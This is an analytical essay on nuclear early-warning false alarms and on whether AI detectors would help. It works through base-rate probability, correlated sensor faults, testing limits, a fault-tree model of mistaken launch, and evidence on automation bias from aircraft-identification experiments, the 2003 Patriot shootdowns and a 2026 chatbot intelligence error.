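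Even the best-documented false alarms have gaps in their records. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, recalled a phone call at three in the morning that reported 2,200 incoming missiles, and said he was a minute from calling the president when he learned that the warning was false. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The time of the call fits the June alarm, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. However, Robert Gates, later a CIA director, attributed the warning to exercise tapes in his memoirs, which fits the November alarm.

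Official accounts need checking too. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), the State Department told NATO allies that fighters had taken off in November because of an earlier alert. Scott Sagan found that there had been no such alert. Officials also disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, but in 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

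Many false alarms left little or no public trace. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data produced by its own computers and communications equipment, though its spokesmen estimated that this happened two or three times a year. The public did not learn of an alarm on 28 May 1980 until 2012. GAO found in 1985 that false reports had continued after NORAD's repairs. The alarms that became public quickly tended to be those with visible effects, such as fighters taking off.

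It is hard to judge from the record how well people catch errors. No false alarm has caused a nuclear launch, but that could be because the checks worked or because of luck. If each serious alarm had carried a 10 per cent chance of a launch, there would still have been a 59 per cent chance of getting through five without one, so five good outcomes do not show that the risk per alarm was low. At the same risk, the chance of getting through 50 would have been only about 0.5 per cent, so 50 good outcomes would be much stronger evidence that the checks worked. Nobody outside the nuclear-armed governments knows whether the number of serious alarms is closer to five or 50.

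A developer who trained an AI program on the published alarms would have only a handful of examples, mostly American and mostly more than 40 years old, from equipment that has since been replaced. Classified files would provide many more, but only to the country that kept them. Almost all the public records come from the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, and the other seven nuclear-armed states have published no comparable reviews. If China's new warning system has already produced a serious false alarm, outsiders may not learn of it for decades.

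## How reliable a detector must be when attacks almost never happen

There are too few old false alarms to judge from them how far officers should trust a new AI detector, but simple probability can show how accurate it would have to be. The chance that an alarm is real depends on the detector's error rates and on how often attacks happen (the base rate). The base rate for nuclear attack is close to zero, so most alarms from even a very accurate detector will be false.

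People who search for other rare things have the same problem. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) describes a search for radio signals in which only 10 in a million are artificial. Software that recognised all 10, but also wrongly flagged one natural signal in 1,000, would flag about 1,010 signals, of which only about 1 per cent would be artificial.

### The same alarm in peacetime and in a crisis

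Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change the estimated odds of an attack:

*odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the detector raises an alarm during an attack, divided by the chance that it raises one for a harmless event.

The figures in this example are invented. A detector misses 0.1 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless events, so an attack is 999 times as likely as a harmless event to trigger an alarm (a likelihood ratio of 0.999 ÷ 0.001). In peacetime, crews see 200 ambiguous events a year, and the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year. That makes about two million harmless events for every attack. An alarm raises the odds that an event is an attack from 1 in 2,000,000 to 999 in 2,000,000, so about 1 alarm in 2,000 is real.

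Now suppose a crisis brings a 1 in 100 chance of an attack in a week. Crews see four ambiguous events that week, about the same rate as before. The odds that any one of them is an attack start at 1 to 400. An alarm from the same detector raises them to 999 to 400, so the alarm is about 71 per cent likely to be real.

In peacetime, this detector would give a false alarm about once every five years. Officers could assume every alarm was false and almost certainly be right, but a 1 in 2,000 chance of nuclear attack is still a good reason to check the radars. In the crisis, the alarm would be dangerous because officers would have good reason to believe it. A leader who retaliated when the alarm had a 71 per cent chance of being real would have a 29 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

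The probability of attack needed to justify a launch depends on how bad each error would be. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) includes this kind of trade-off in a model of when intelligence analysts should issue alerts. If a leader thought a mistaken launch would be ten times worse than failing to launch during a real attack, launching would make sense only if the odds of an attack were better than 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent. The table shows how low a single detector's false-alarm rate would have to be for its alarms to reach different levels of certainty.

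| Chance that an alarm is real | Highest false-alarm rate, peacetime | Highest false-alarm rate, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 million events | 1 in 400 events |
| 91% | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| 99% | about 1 in 200 million | about 1 in 40,000 |

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) suggests that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Reducing false alarms would do much more to strengthen an alarm as evidence of an attack. In the example, halving the false-alarm rate would double the likelihood ratio, while halving the rate of missed attacks would raise it only from 999 to 999.5. A lower miss rate matters mainly when there is no alarm, because it gives officers more reason to believe that no attack is coming.

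Reducing false alarms also makes the remaining alarms more convincing. If AI cut the detector's false-alarm rate to a tenth, the probability that a crisis alarm was real would rise from 71 to about 96 per cent. Leaders would face far fewer false alarms but would be more likely to act on each one. The total risk would fall by up to nine-tenths if leaders responded to alarms as before, and by less if they had waited for more evidence at 71 per cent but no longer did so at 96.

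The crisis figures also depend on the 1 in 100 chance of attack, which no sensor can measure. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the original alarm would be only 20 per cent likely to be real. If it were 1 in 10, the alarm would be about 96 per cent likely to be real. Officials' fear of an attack can therefore matter as much as the quality of the software. The detector might also do worse in a crisis. If unusual military activity made it wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless events, an alarm would again be only 20 per cent likely to be real, even with a 1 in 100 chance of attack.

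American procedures once took this fear into account more crudely. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and needed a positive indication from only two of the three to report high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence already pointed to an attack, so a positive indication from either satellites or radars was enough. In the example, NORAD would report high confidence when the chance of attack was 71 per cent. Blair also wrote that NORAD was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as evidence of attack.

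A trained classifier can contain a hidden assumption about the base rate. Suppose engineers train one on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it gives a new event a 94 per cent probability of being an attack. That figure is correct only where half of all events are attacks. It implies a likelihood ratio of about 16, so under the invented figures the true chance would be about 1 in 128,000 in peacetime and 4 per cent in the crisis. Engineers know how to correct for this, but only if they have a base rate. It would be safer for the software to report the strength of the sensor evidence and for people, who can argue about it openly, to estimate the chance of war.

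### Adding a second detector

A second detector with the same error rates helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first one's. Their combined likelihood ratio would be 999 × 999, or nearly a million, and about 33 per cent of double alarms in peacetime would be real.

A shared fault that made both detectors wrongly flag the same one in 10,000 harmless events would remove most of that benefit, reducing the combined likelihood ratio to about 9,900.

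| | Independent detectors | Shared fault in 1 event in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| False double alarms | 1 in a million events | 101 in a million |
| Chance a double alarm is real, peacetime | 33% | 0.5% |
| Chance a double alarm is real, crisis | 99.96% | 96% |

In peacetime, the main danger is that officers who don't know about the fault will believe a double alarm too readily. In a crisis, about one double alarm in 26 is false, but an officer who assumed the alarms were independent would expect one in 2,500. This difference is easy to miss because the crisis figures look similar in the two columns.

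The shared fault also limits what multi-model voting can achieve. Three independent models, each with a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, would produce a false majority about three times in a million events. The shared fault would raise that to about 103. Adding more models could remove the three independent errors but not the 100 caused by the shared fault, so a peacetime alarm would never be much more than 0.5 per cent likely to be real. Engineers would therefore have to measure how often the models fail together before they could say how much voting helps.

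Dual phenomenology does better because satellites and radars are less likely to produce the same error. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a US Navy thesis (Marsh, 1985), assumed that satellites and radars together gave one false alarm a year, at random times. A mistaken launch against a supposed attack by land-based missiles required a second false alarm to begin within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of that is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, so Marsh expected it about once in 19,467 years. If a president was willing to act on one sensor, her lower limit for the expected time before a mistaken launch was one year.

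Marsh thought even the longer figure was too pessimistic, because she had counted two false alarms from the same type of sensor as a coincidence. But the calculation assumes that the two types of sensor produce false alarms independently. If even one false alarm in 1,000 came from a fault that affected both types, the expected wait would fall below 1,000 years.

Shared faults of this kind are quite plausible, since three of the five alarms on GAO's list began in the computers, not the sensors. An AI program that merged the satellite and radar readings before anyone saw them would remove some of the protection Marsh calculated.

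A second sensor can also weaken an alarm. In the crisis example, if a radar with the same error rates as the satellite detected nothing, that result would exactly cancel the satellite's alarm and return the odds of an attack to 1 to 400. Waiting a few minutes for the radar could therefore lower the estimated chance of an attack from 71 per cent to a quarter of 1 per cent. This could help more than most changes to the satellite software, at least when missiles are in flight long enough for a radar to detect them in time.

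### Proving that a detector is good enough

Engineers might build a detector that wrongly flagged only one harmless event in a million, but they would struggle to prove it. If the true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarm in *n* independent events is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a detector raises no false alarms in *n* events, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

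| False-alarm rate to prove | Events needed without a false alarm | Time at 200 events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 15,000 years |

These figures assume no false alarms during the test. A single one would raise the number of events needed to show a rate below one in a million from 3 million to about 4.7 million. Retraining the model would also create a new detector, and the old record would not strictly apply to it. Frequent retraining, which the Defense Innovation Unit favours, therefore conflicts with building a long record for any one version.

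Testing on raw tracks would go faster. Space Systems Command reports 6,500 potential missile events a month. At that rate, three million would take about 38 years to collect, but engineers could replay old recordings in far less time. However, a detector could handle millions of easy tracks perfectly and still fail on the few that look like an attack. The events also have to be independent. A thousand recordings of glare from the same satellite in the same season contain much less information than a thousand unrelated events.

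The rule of three cannot put an upper limit on how often a detector would miss an attack, because that requires dividing by the number of past attacks, and no large nuclear attack is on record.

Simulation is the obvious way around both problems. A computer can generate three million harmless events in days, and as many attacks as the engineers want. It can vary the Sun's position, cloud cover, missile type and the condition of each sensor, and it can produce thousands of examples of a combination that a crew might see once in a century. Engineers can also insert a simulated missile plume into a real recording to keep the background realistic. These tests are very good at finding faults, and a detector that fails them is unfit for use.

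Passing a simulated test doesn't establish a detector's real false-alarm rate, because the test measures the rate only in the simulated world. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one simulated event in a million as an attack, but one in every 1,000 harmless real events is of a kind the simulation leaves out. If the detector wrongly flags a tenth of those omitted events, its real false-alarm rate will be about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the test suggested. Running another billion events in the same simulation would not reveal the problem.

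The Thule radar's designers made this kind of omission when they didn't account for the rising Moon, and they would probably have left it out of a simulation too.

Engineers can check part of a simulation by comparing the false alarms it predicts with those that crews actually see. If real sensors produce kinds of events that the simulation never generates, the simulation is incomplete. This check improves with experience, but by the rule of three, a period without such surprises only puts an upper limit on how often they occur.

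Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the United States tests even the existing system, because the government withheld the required sample sizes and confidence levels. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 Strategic Command instruction on testing nuclear weapons and launch procedures. Hayes thinks that AI would need additional measures, including false-positive and false-negative rates and failures common to several systems. He also cites an argument by Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, that peacetime tests predict wartime performance poorly because the command system would change abruptly under attack. Carter was writing about communications in a nuclear war, so his argument applies only partly to warning, though crisis procedures also differ from peacetime ones.

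### The American conference counts, 1977–83

The only long series of official American figures on how far ambiguous events progressed, which Marsh obtained from NORAD, is more than 40 years old.

| Year | Routine missile conferences | Conferences to evaluate a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
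| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

From 1977 to 1983, officers held 999 conferences to evaluate a possible threat and six threat assessment conferences. That is a rate of about 0.6 per cent, six times the invented detector's false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The rate was 1.8 per cent from 1977 to 1980, but there were no threat assessment conferences in the next three years, after NORAD had changed its equipment and procedures. By the rule of three, 659 evaluations without one show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen below about 0.46 per cent. The improvement was probably real, but three years without a threat assessment conference could not show that the rate was as low as 0.1 per cent.

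These conferences were a normal response to foreign missile launches, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* explains, so not all of them were malfunctions. The rise in evaluations had alarmed some researchers, but Marsh attributed it to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and new criteria for calling a conference. The threat assessment conferences also had mixed causes. The one that Odom recorded in March 1980 followed four real Soviet launches.

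GAO's list has three threat assessment conferences in 1980, while Marsh's table has two. The sample is so small that this difference changes the total by a sixth.

### A model of mistaken launch

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used these counts to estimate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because of a false warning. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back through the events that could cause it. The model multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen, and adds the rates of routes that would each be enough on their own.

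In the peacetime route, a false alarm reaches a threat assessment conference, officers pass it on to a missile attack conference with the president or the Russian equivalent, and the leader orders a launch. The crisis route has the same steps, but an early-stage alarm can also go forward if officers cannot resolve it in time. This reflects the assumption that both countries require two kinds of sensor in calm periods but would accept one in a crisis. The model also includes a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for a strike by the other, though this adds little to the estimated risk.

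Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Barrett and colleagues gave each one a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. They then repeated this assuming that leaders would never launch on a false warning outside a crisis.

| Estimated yearly chance of a mistaken launch | Possible in peacetime and crisis | Possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
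| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

On the first assumption, about half the average risk comes from peacetime. In the model, the most likely frequency of crises is one every 50 years, and each lasts 13 to 30 days. Crises therefore take up about half a day per year on average, so the risk on a day of crisis is several hundred times the risk on an ordinary day.

How much peacetime adds to the yearly risk depends almost entirely on how leaders would respond to a peacetime false alarm. The hypothetical detector gives one false alarm every five years in peacetime. If a one-week crisis occurred every 50 years, the detector would give a false alarm during a crisis only about once in 12,500 years, so peacetime false alarms would be about 2,500 times as common. Even if leaders always launched on a crisis alarm, peacetime would carry the greater risk if they launched on more than about one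 in 2,500 peacetime alarms.

The political scientist Michael Wallace thought peacetime safeguards were strong enough to prevent a launch on a false alarm, but he told Peace Magazine that "during a crisis, they take the locks off." Leaders have not launched on any peacetime false alarm, which gives his view some support, but there have been too few serious cases to rule out a one-in-2,500 chance of a launch.

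Barrett and colleagues could not measure that chance either. They knew of one case in which a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a false warning, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. For peacetime, they started from complete ignorance and added that one case, which gave an average one in three chance of a launch. For a crisis they had no cases, so they treated every probability from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely, which averages one in two. These are standard ways to express ignorance, and they keep the model from assuming that something is impossible because it has not happened, but they probably make the average results too high.

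The crisis estimate implies that more than a third of such crises would end in a mistaken launch, since it puts the yearly risk at 1 per cent and the model averages one crisis in about 37 years. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) had found in *Accidental Nuclear War* that, if both sides were ready to launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. Marsh had already criticised earlier work by two of them for counting every evaluation of a possible threat as a false alarm and for assuming that an unresolved false alarm would automatically lead to a launch. Barrett and colleagues' model avoids the second assumption by giving leaders a choice, but it keeps much of the first because its crisis route starts from the same evaluations.

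In the peacetime route, the model treats a threat assessment conference as a warning confirmed by a second kind of sensor. Marsh noted that several of the real conferences took place without such confirmation, and that NORAD would probably not have called them under the 1985 rules. The model may therefore count some weak false alarms as strong ones.

### Which numbers AI could change

The model is more useful for comparing causes of risk than for predicting the year a disaster will happen. Better warning software could directly affect some of the model's terms but have almost no effect on others.

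| Term | Value in the model | Possible effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage alarms in each country | 43 to 255 a year | Fewer, if it filters well |
| Threat assessment conferences in each country | None or two a year | Fewer, or more if it raises alarms of its own |
| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Shorter, if officers can check its reasons |
| Time available to decide | Almost none to about 25 minutes | Little, because flight time largely sets it |
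| Chance that a leader launches | One in three in peacetime and one in two in a crisis, on average | Lower or higher, depending on how convincing the alarm is |

The time to resolve an alarm may be the most promising of these. The model assumes that the chance of an alarm remaining unresolved falls exponentially with time. If American officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and have about 20 minutes in a crisis when the alarm concerns land-based missiles, only 0.3 per cent of those alarms are still unresolved at the deadline. For a submarine-launched missile, they have about three and a quarter minutes, and 40 per cent are still unresolved. AI that halved the average resolution time would cut that to about 16 per cent. For a submarine attack on Russia, the model's most likely decision time is effectively zero, so better software could not resolve the alarm in time.

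Barrett and colleagues tested a way to lengthen the deadline instead. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. Keeping both countries' forces off alert half the time would cut the risk roughly in half. Neither step requires AI, though each has its own verification problems.

When false alarms became less common in the model, which is the main benefit that supporters expect from AI, the estimated risk fell less than proportionally. This was mostly because of the statistical method. The model estimates the chance that officers will pass a false alarm to the leader partly from how many they have stopped in the past, so fewer past alarms give less evidence that officers can stop them. The result does not show that real officers would become worse at stopping false alarms, although people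 who seldom see them might also get less practice at recognising them.

The uncertainty is much larger than any of these effects. The top of the model's 90 per cent range is 350 times the bottom when launches are possible in peacetime, and 5,000 times the bottom when they are possible only in a crisis. No mistaken launch happened in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, but that narrows these ranges very little. By the rule of three, it shows only that the yearly risk was below about 8 per cent.

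Other estimates differ in which causes of nuclear war they count. Barrett and colleagues cite Martin Hellman's estimate of roughly 1 per cent a year for nuclear war between the United States and Russia from all causes, but their own model uses his figures for how often crises occur, so the two estimates are not independent. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds*, put the expected chance of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50 per cent, which would mean at least 1 per cent a year if the risk had been constant. His figure includes nuclear wars that would start when a crisis or conventional war escalated without a false alarm.

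If AI halved the rate of false alarms, it could cut the model's median risk from 0.9 per cent a year to about 0.45 per cent at best. That would be worthwhile, but nobody could confirm it by waiting to see whether a mistaken launch occurred. By the rule of three, it would take more than 330 years without a mistaken launch to show that the yearly risk was even below 0.9 per cent.

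## Whether people would catch the machine's mistakes

A false alarm can lead to a launch only if people believe it. Supporters of using AI in warning systems, specialists who would limit it to maintenance, and critics all rely on someone to catch its errors.

This check's value depends on how often an officer rejects false alarms and accepts real ones. In the invented crisis, the detector's alarm was 71 per cent likely to be real. The table adds an officer who reviews the alarm and makes mistakes independently of the detector. The officer's rates are also invented.

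| Officer | Accepts false alarms | Accepts real alarms | Chance an accepted alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with every alarm | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Usually defers | 50% | 99% | 83% |
| Checks carefully | 8% | 90% | 97% |

An officer who agrees with every alarm adds no evidence about whether an attack is real. When the careful officer accepts an alarm, it becomes much stronger evidence of an attack, but this officer also dismisses one real attack in ten.

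### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, without enough checking. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for example by reporting glare as a missile. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. If a filter discarded the track of a real launch, the crew would see nothing unusual and have no reason to look further.

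More accurate software can make people check it less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is understandable, since checking a machine that is nearly always right seldom turns up a mistake.

Much of the benefit of a better detector could be lost if officers accept more of its false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, and officers accept 8 per cent of those false alarms. Eight false alarms then get through for every 100,000 harmless events. If engineers cut the detector's error rate to a tenth but officers came to accept half of its false alarms, five would still get through, a drop of less than half.

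People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine that is right. A crew that has seen many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. This habit would rarely matter in peacetime, but officers could carry it into a crisis. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites earlier research finding that people trust an AI system less after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable.

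Distrust of a machine can also cause a wrongful attack. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

In the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds.

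In most test rounds, people gave an answer, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and then chose whether to change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being in testing, and randomly made its advice right or wrong.

People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Their reliance on AI rose and then fell with how much they knew about it. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

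However, these figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so more switching does not necessarily mean more automation bias. The curve mainly shows how willing people were to take advice. People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

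Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by looking carefully, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and AI knowledge.

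The cadets' training may explain part of this gap, but the study can't show how much. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they did not compare cadets with and without AI training. The two surveys also took place three years apart.

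Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concluded that distrust was much more common than excessive trust. That figure probably exaggerates distrust. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the analysis contains 1,592 easier rounds with AI advice, and 702 people would have completed only about 1,580 in total, whether or not the AI agreed with them. The analysis therefore seems to include many rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If so, the rates for following wrong advice are probably too low, because some people had already made the same mistake as the AI.

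The survey participants identified aircraft alone, in a few seconds and with no consequences for mistakes, whereas nuclear warning officers work in teams, have minutes and know what a mistake could cause. These differences would probably make officers more careful. But the AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, while a warning program would be right about almost every routine launch. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that officers would check such a program less.

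The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because nobody had to notice something the AI had failed to flag. Errors of omission are the more important kind for a filter that discards tracks. The results make it plausible that training helps people reject bad advice, but they do not show how often a NORAD crew would accept a false alarm.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A closer comparison comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriot used fixed rules, not a trained model, to classify what its radar detected.

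One of the aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot's computer misidentified the descending plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, almost certainly because of a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, following their rules for self-defence, and killed both men on board the Tornado.

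The British inquiry found that the Patriot's rules for recognising these missiles were too broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

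The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of nearby air traffic. They also lacked the codes for a second electronic query that all coalition aircraft used. A person was able to stop the launch, but had neither the time nor the information to see why the computer was wrong.

Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that another battery shot down an American fighter, bringing the death toll to three. The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed both cases and still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Its crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths.

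Part of the problem was that friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile the Patriots engaged. The two mistaken shootings were rare relative to sorties, at one for every 20,500, but they made up two of the 11 engagements in the board's summary. The board concluded that the largely automatic procedures, and the training to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly planes. It recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training.

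The shootings are good evidence that having a person approve a decision is not enough, but weaker evidence of automation bias in individuals. The crew that shot down the Tornado did what their rules and training required. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction, placing the fault with commanders if they write procedures that require people to trust a machine more than its accuracy warrants.

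The Patriot crews, like a nuclear warning crew, had to judge a radar track under a deadline. But they were at war, could fire on their own authority and believed they were under attack. More people review an American nuclear warning, and they can usually check it against a second kind of sensor. These extra checks would help most if the people making them could see evidence that the software had not already interpreted.

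### The Chinese ship, 2026

The best-known recent case of people nearly acting on an AI error involved an intelligence report rather than a sensor. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN cited four unnamed people familiar with the incident, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

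Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives a fuller account of what CNN's sources said. An analyst at US Special Operations Command received information about the ship's cargo list from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

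US forces were preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board it and military aircraft already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot to prepare it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so it could not independently confirm that the report was wrong. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's questions. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that it is unclear exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion or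 how officials discovered the mistake.

The claim that the incident almost started a war is one unnamed person's judgement. Boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds would have been a serious provocation, but China could have responded with a protest instead of force. Engadget describes the operation as a near-attack, while the other accounts describe only preparations to board.

If the sources are right, a human check prevented the operation. But neither the analyst nor the people who started preparing to act on the report had caught the error. The check came late, and it was possible only because intercepting a ship takes time, whereas a president responding to a missile warning might have seven minutes.

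The report's standard format may have made the error harder to catch. Military officials are used to treating reports in that format as reliable, and nothing in the format shows that a chatbot supplied the central claim. If officials had known, they might have asked to see the original cargo list sooner. But a trusted format could also hide a mistake that an analyst made without AI.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crisis simulations at Stanford University, made a similar point to Keating. She said poor intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their sources were, but AI makes it much easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from. Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but it is not known what checks the analyst made. A single case also cannot show whether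 AI has made such mistakes more common, because errors that officials quietly correct or never find do not make the news.

An AI-assisted report like this one could affect nuclear warning by changing how likely officials think an attack is. A false report that Russia was preparing its missiles could raise that estimate days before any alarm, and officials would then be more likely to believe a false alarm. By the time a satellite detected something ambiguous, everyone on the conference call might have forgotten where the estimate came from.

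### What might improve the checks

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about a program's output and check it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Simply adding an explanation to an alarm might therefore make people more likely to believe a false one.

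**Showing uncertainty** has some experimental support. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still being tested. The public sample of the same age hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that trained people take notice of information about a program's reliability. The experiment could not show whether the information made their answers more accurate, because the advice was right or wrong at random however Horowitz and Kahn described it. In nuclear warning, the information would also have to be correct, but engineers cannot measure how reliably a program recognises an attack.

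**Labelling AI output** might do little if the label reads only "AI-generated". The aircraft experiments tested this indirectly, since participants knew whether their advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and this made no significant difference to how often the cadets changed their answers. A more useful label would list the original sources and mark which claims a person had checked against them. In the ship incident, officials could then have asked for the cargo list before the aircraft took off. Intelligence experts told CNN that the US government has no single standard for verifying AI output, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China with false intel*.

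**Training on machine errors** would give officers practice that the job rarely provides. The invented detector raises a false alarm about once every five years in peacetime, so an officer could finish a posting without seeing one. Instructors could insert false alarms and missed launches into exercises and record how often crews noticed. They would need separate equipment, because test data in the live system caused the false alarm of November 1979. The goal would be for every officer to know their system's weak points the way Petrov knew his.

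Both Patriot reviews support better training, but neither measured whether it reduced errors. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than people with very little, so a short introductory course could make officers trust a program more without teaching them when it fails.

Exercises would not reveal every kind of launch that a filter wrongly discards in service, so someone would also have to examine a random sample of the discarded tracks. Suppose a filter discards 5,000 tracks a month and five of them are real launches. A person who checked 20 tracks a day would find one of the launches about every seven weeks. This would expose a recurring fault so that it could be fixed, but it would be far too slow to catch an attack.

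Developers can also make software check its sources. After a US strike on an Iranian school killed more than 150 people, probably because of outdated data, the software company Palantir changed its Maven targeting system to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations, according to Keating. This could catch an old record, but the program may repeat its mistake if it misread the source the first time.

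**Keeping an assessment made without AI** follows most directly from Romeo and Conti's review. A warning crew could record its own reading of the sensor data before the software displayed a result. Participants in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing the AI's advice in every round, and in the nine-country survey they kept their original answer about three-quarters of the time. But nobody saw the advice first, so the experiments cannot show whether answering first made people more independent.

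Crews would also need to stay good at judging launches without help. They could assess a random share of routine launches on their own, then compare their answers with the software's. If a crew saw six launches a shift, assessing one in six this way would give it about one unaided judgement per shift. Over time, the comparisons would show which kinds of event the software or the crew got wrong.

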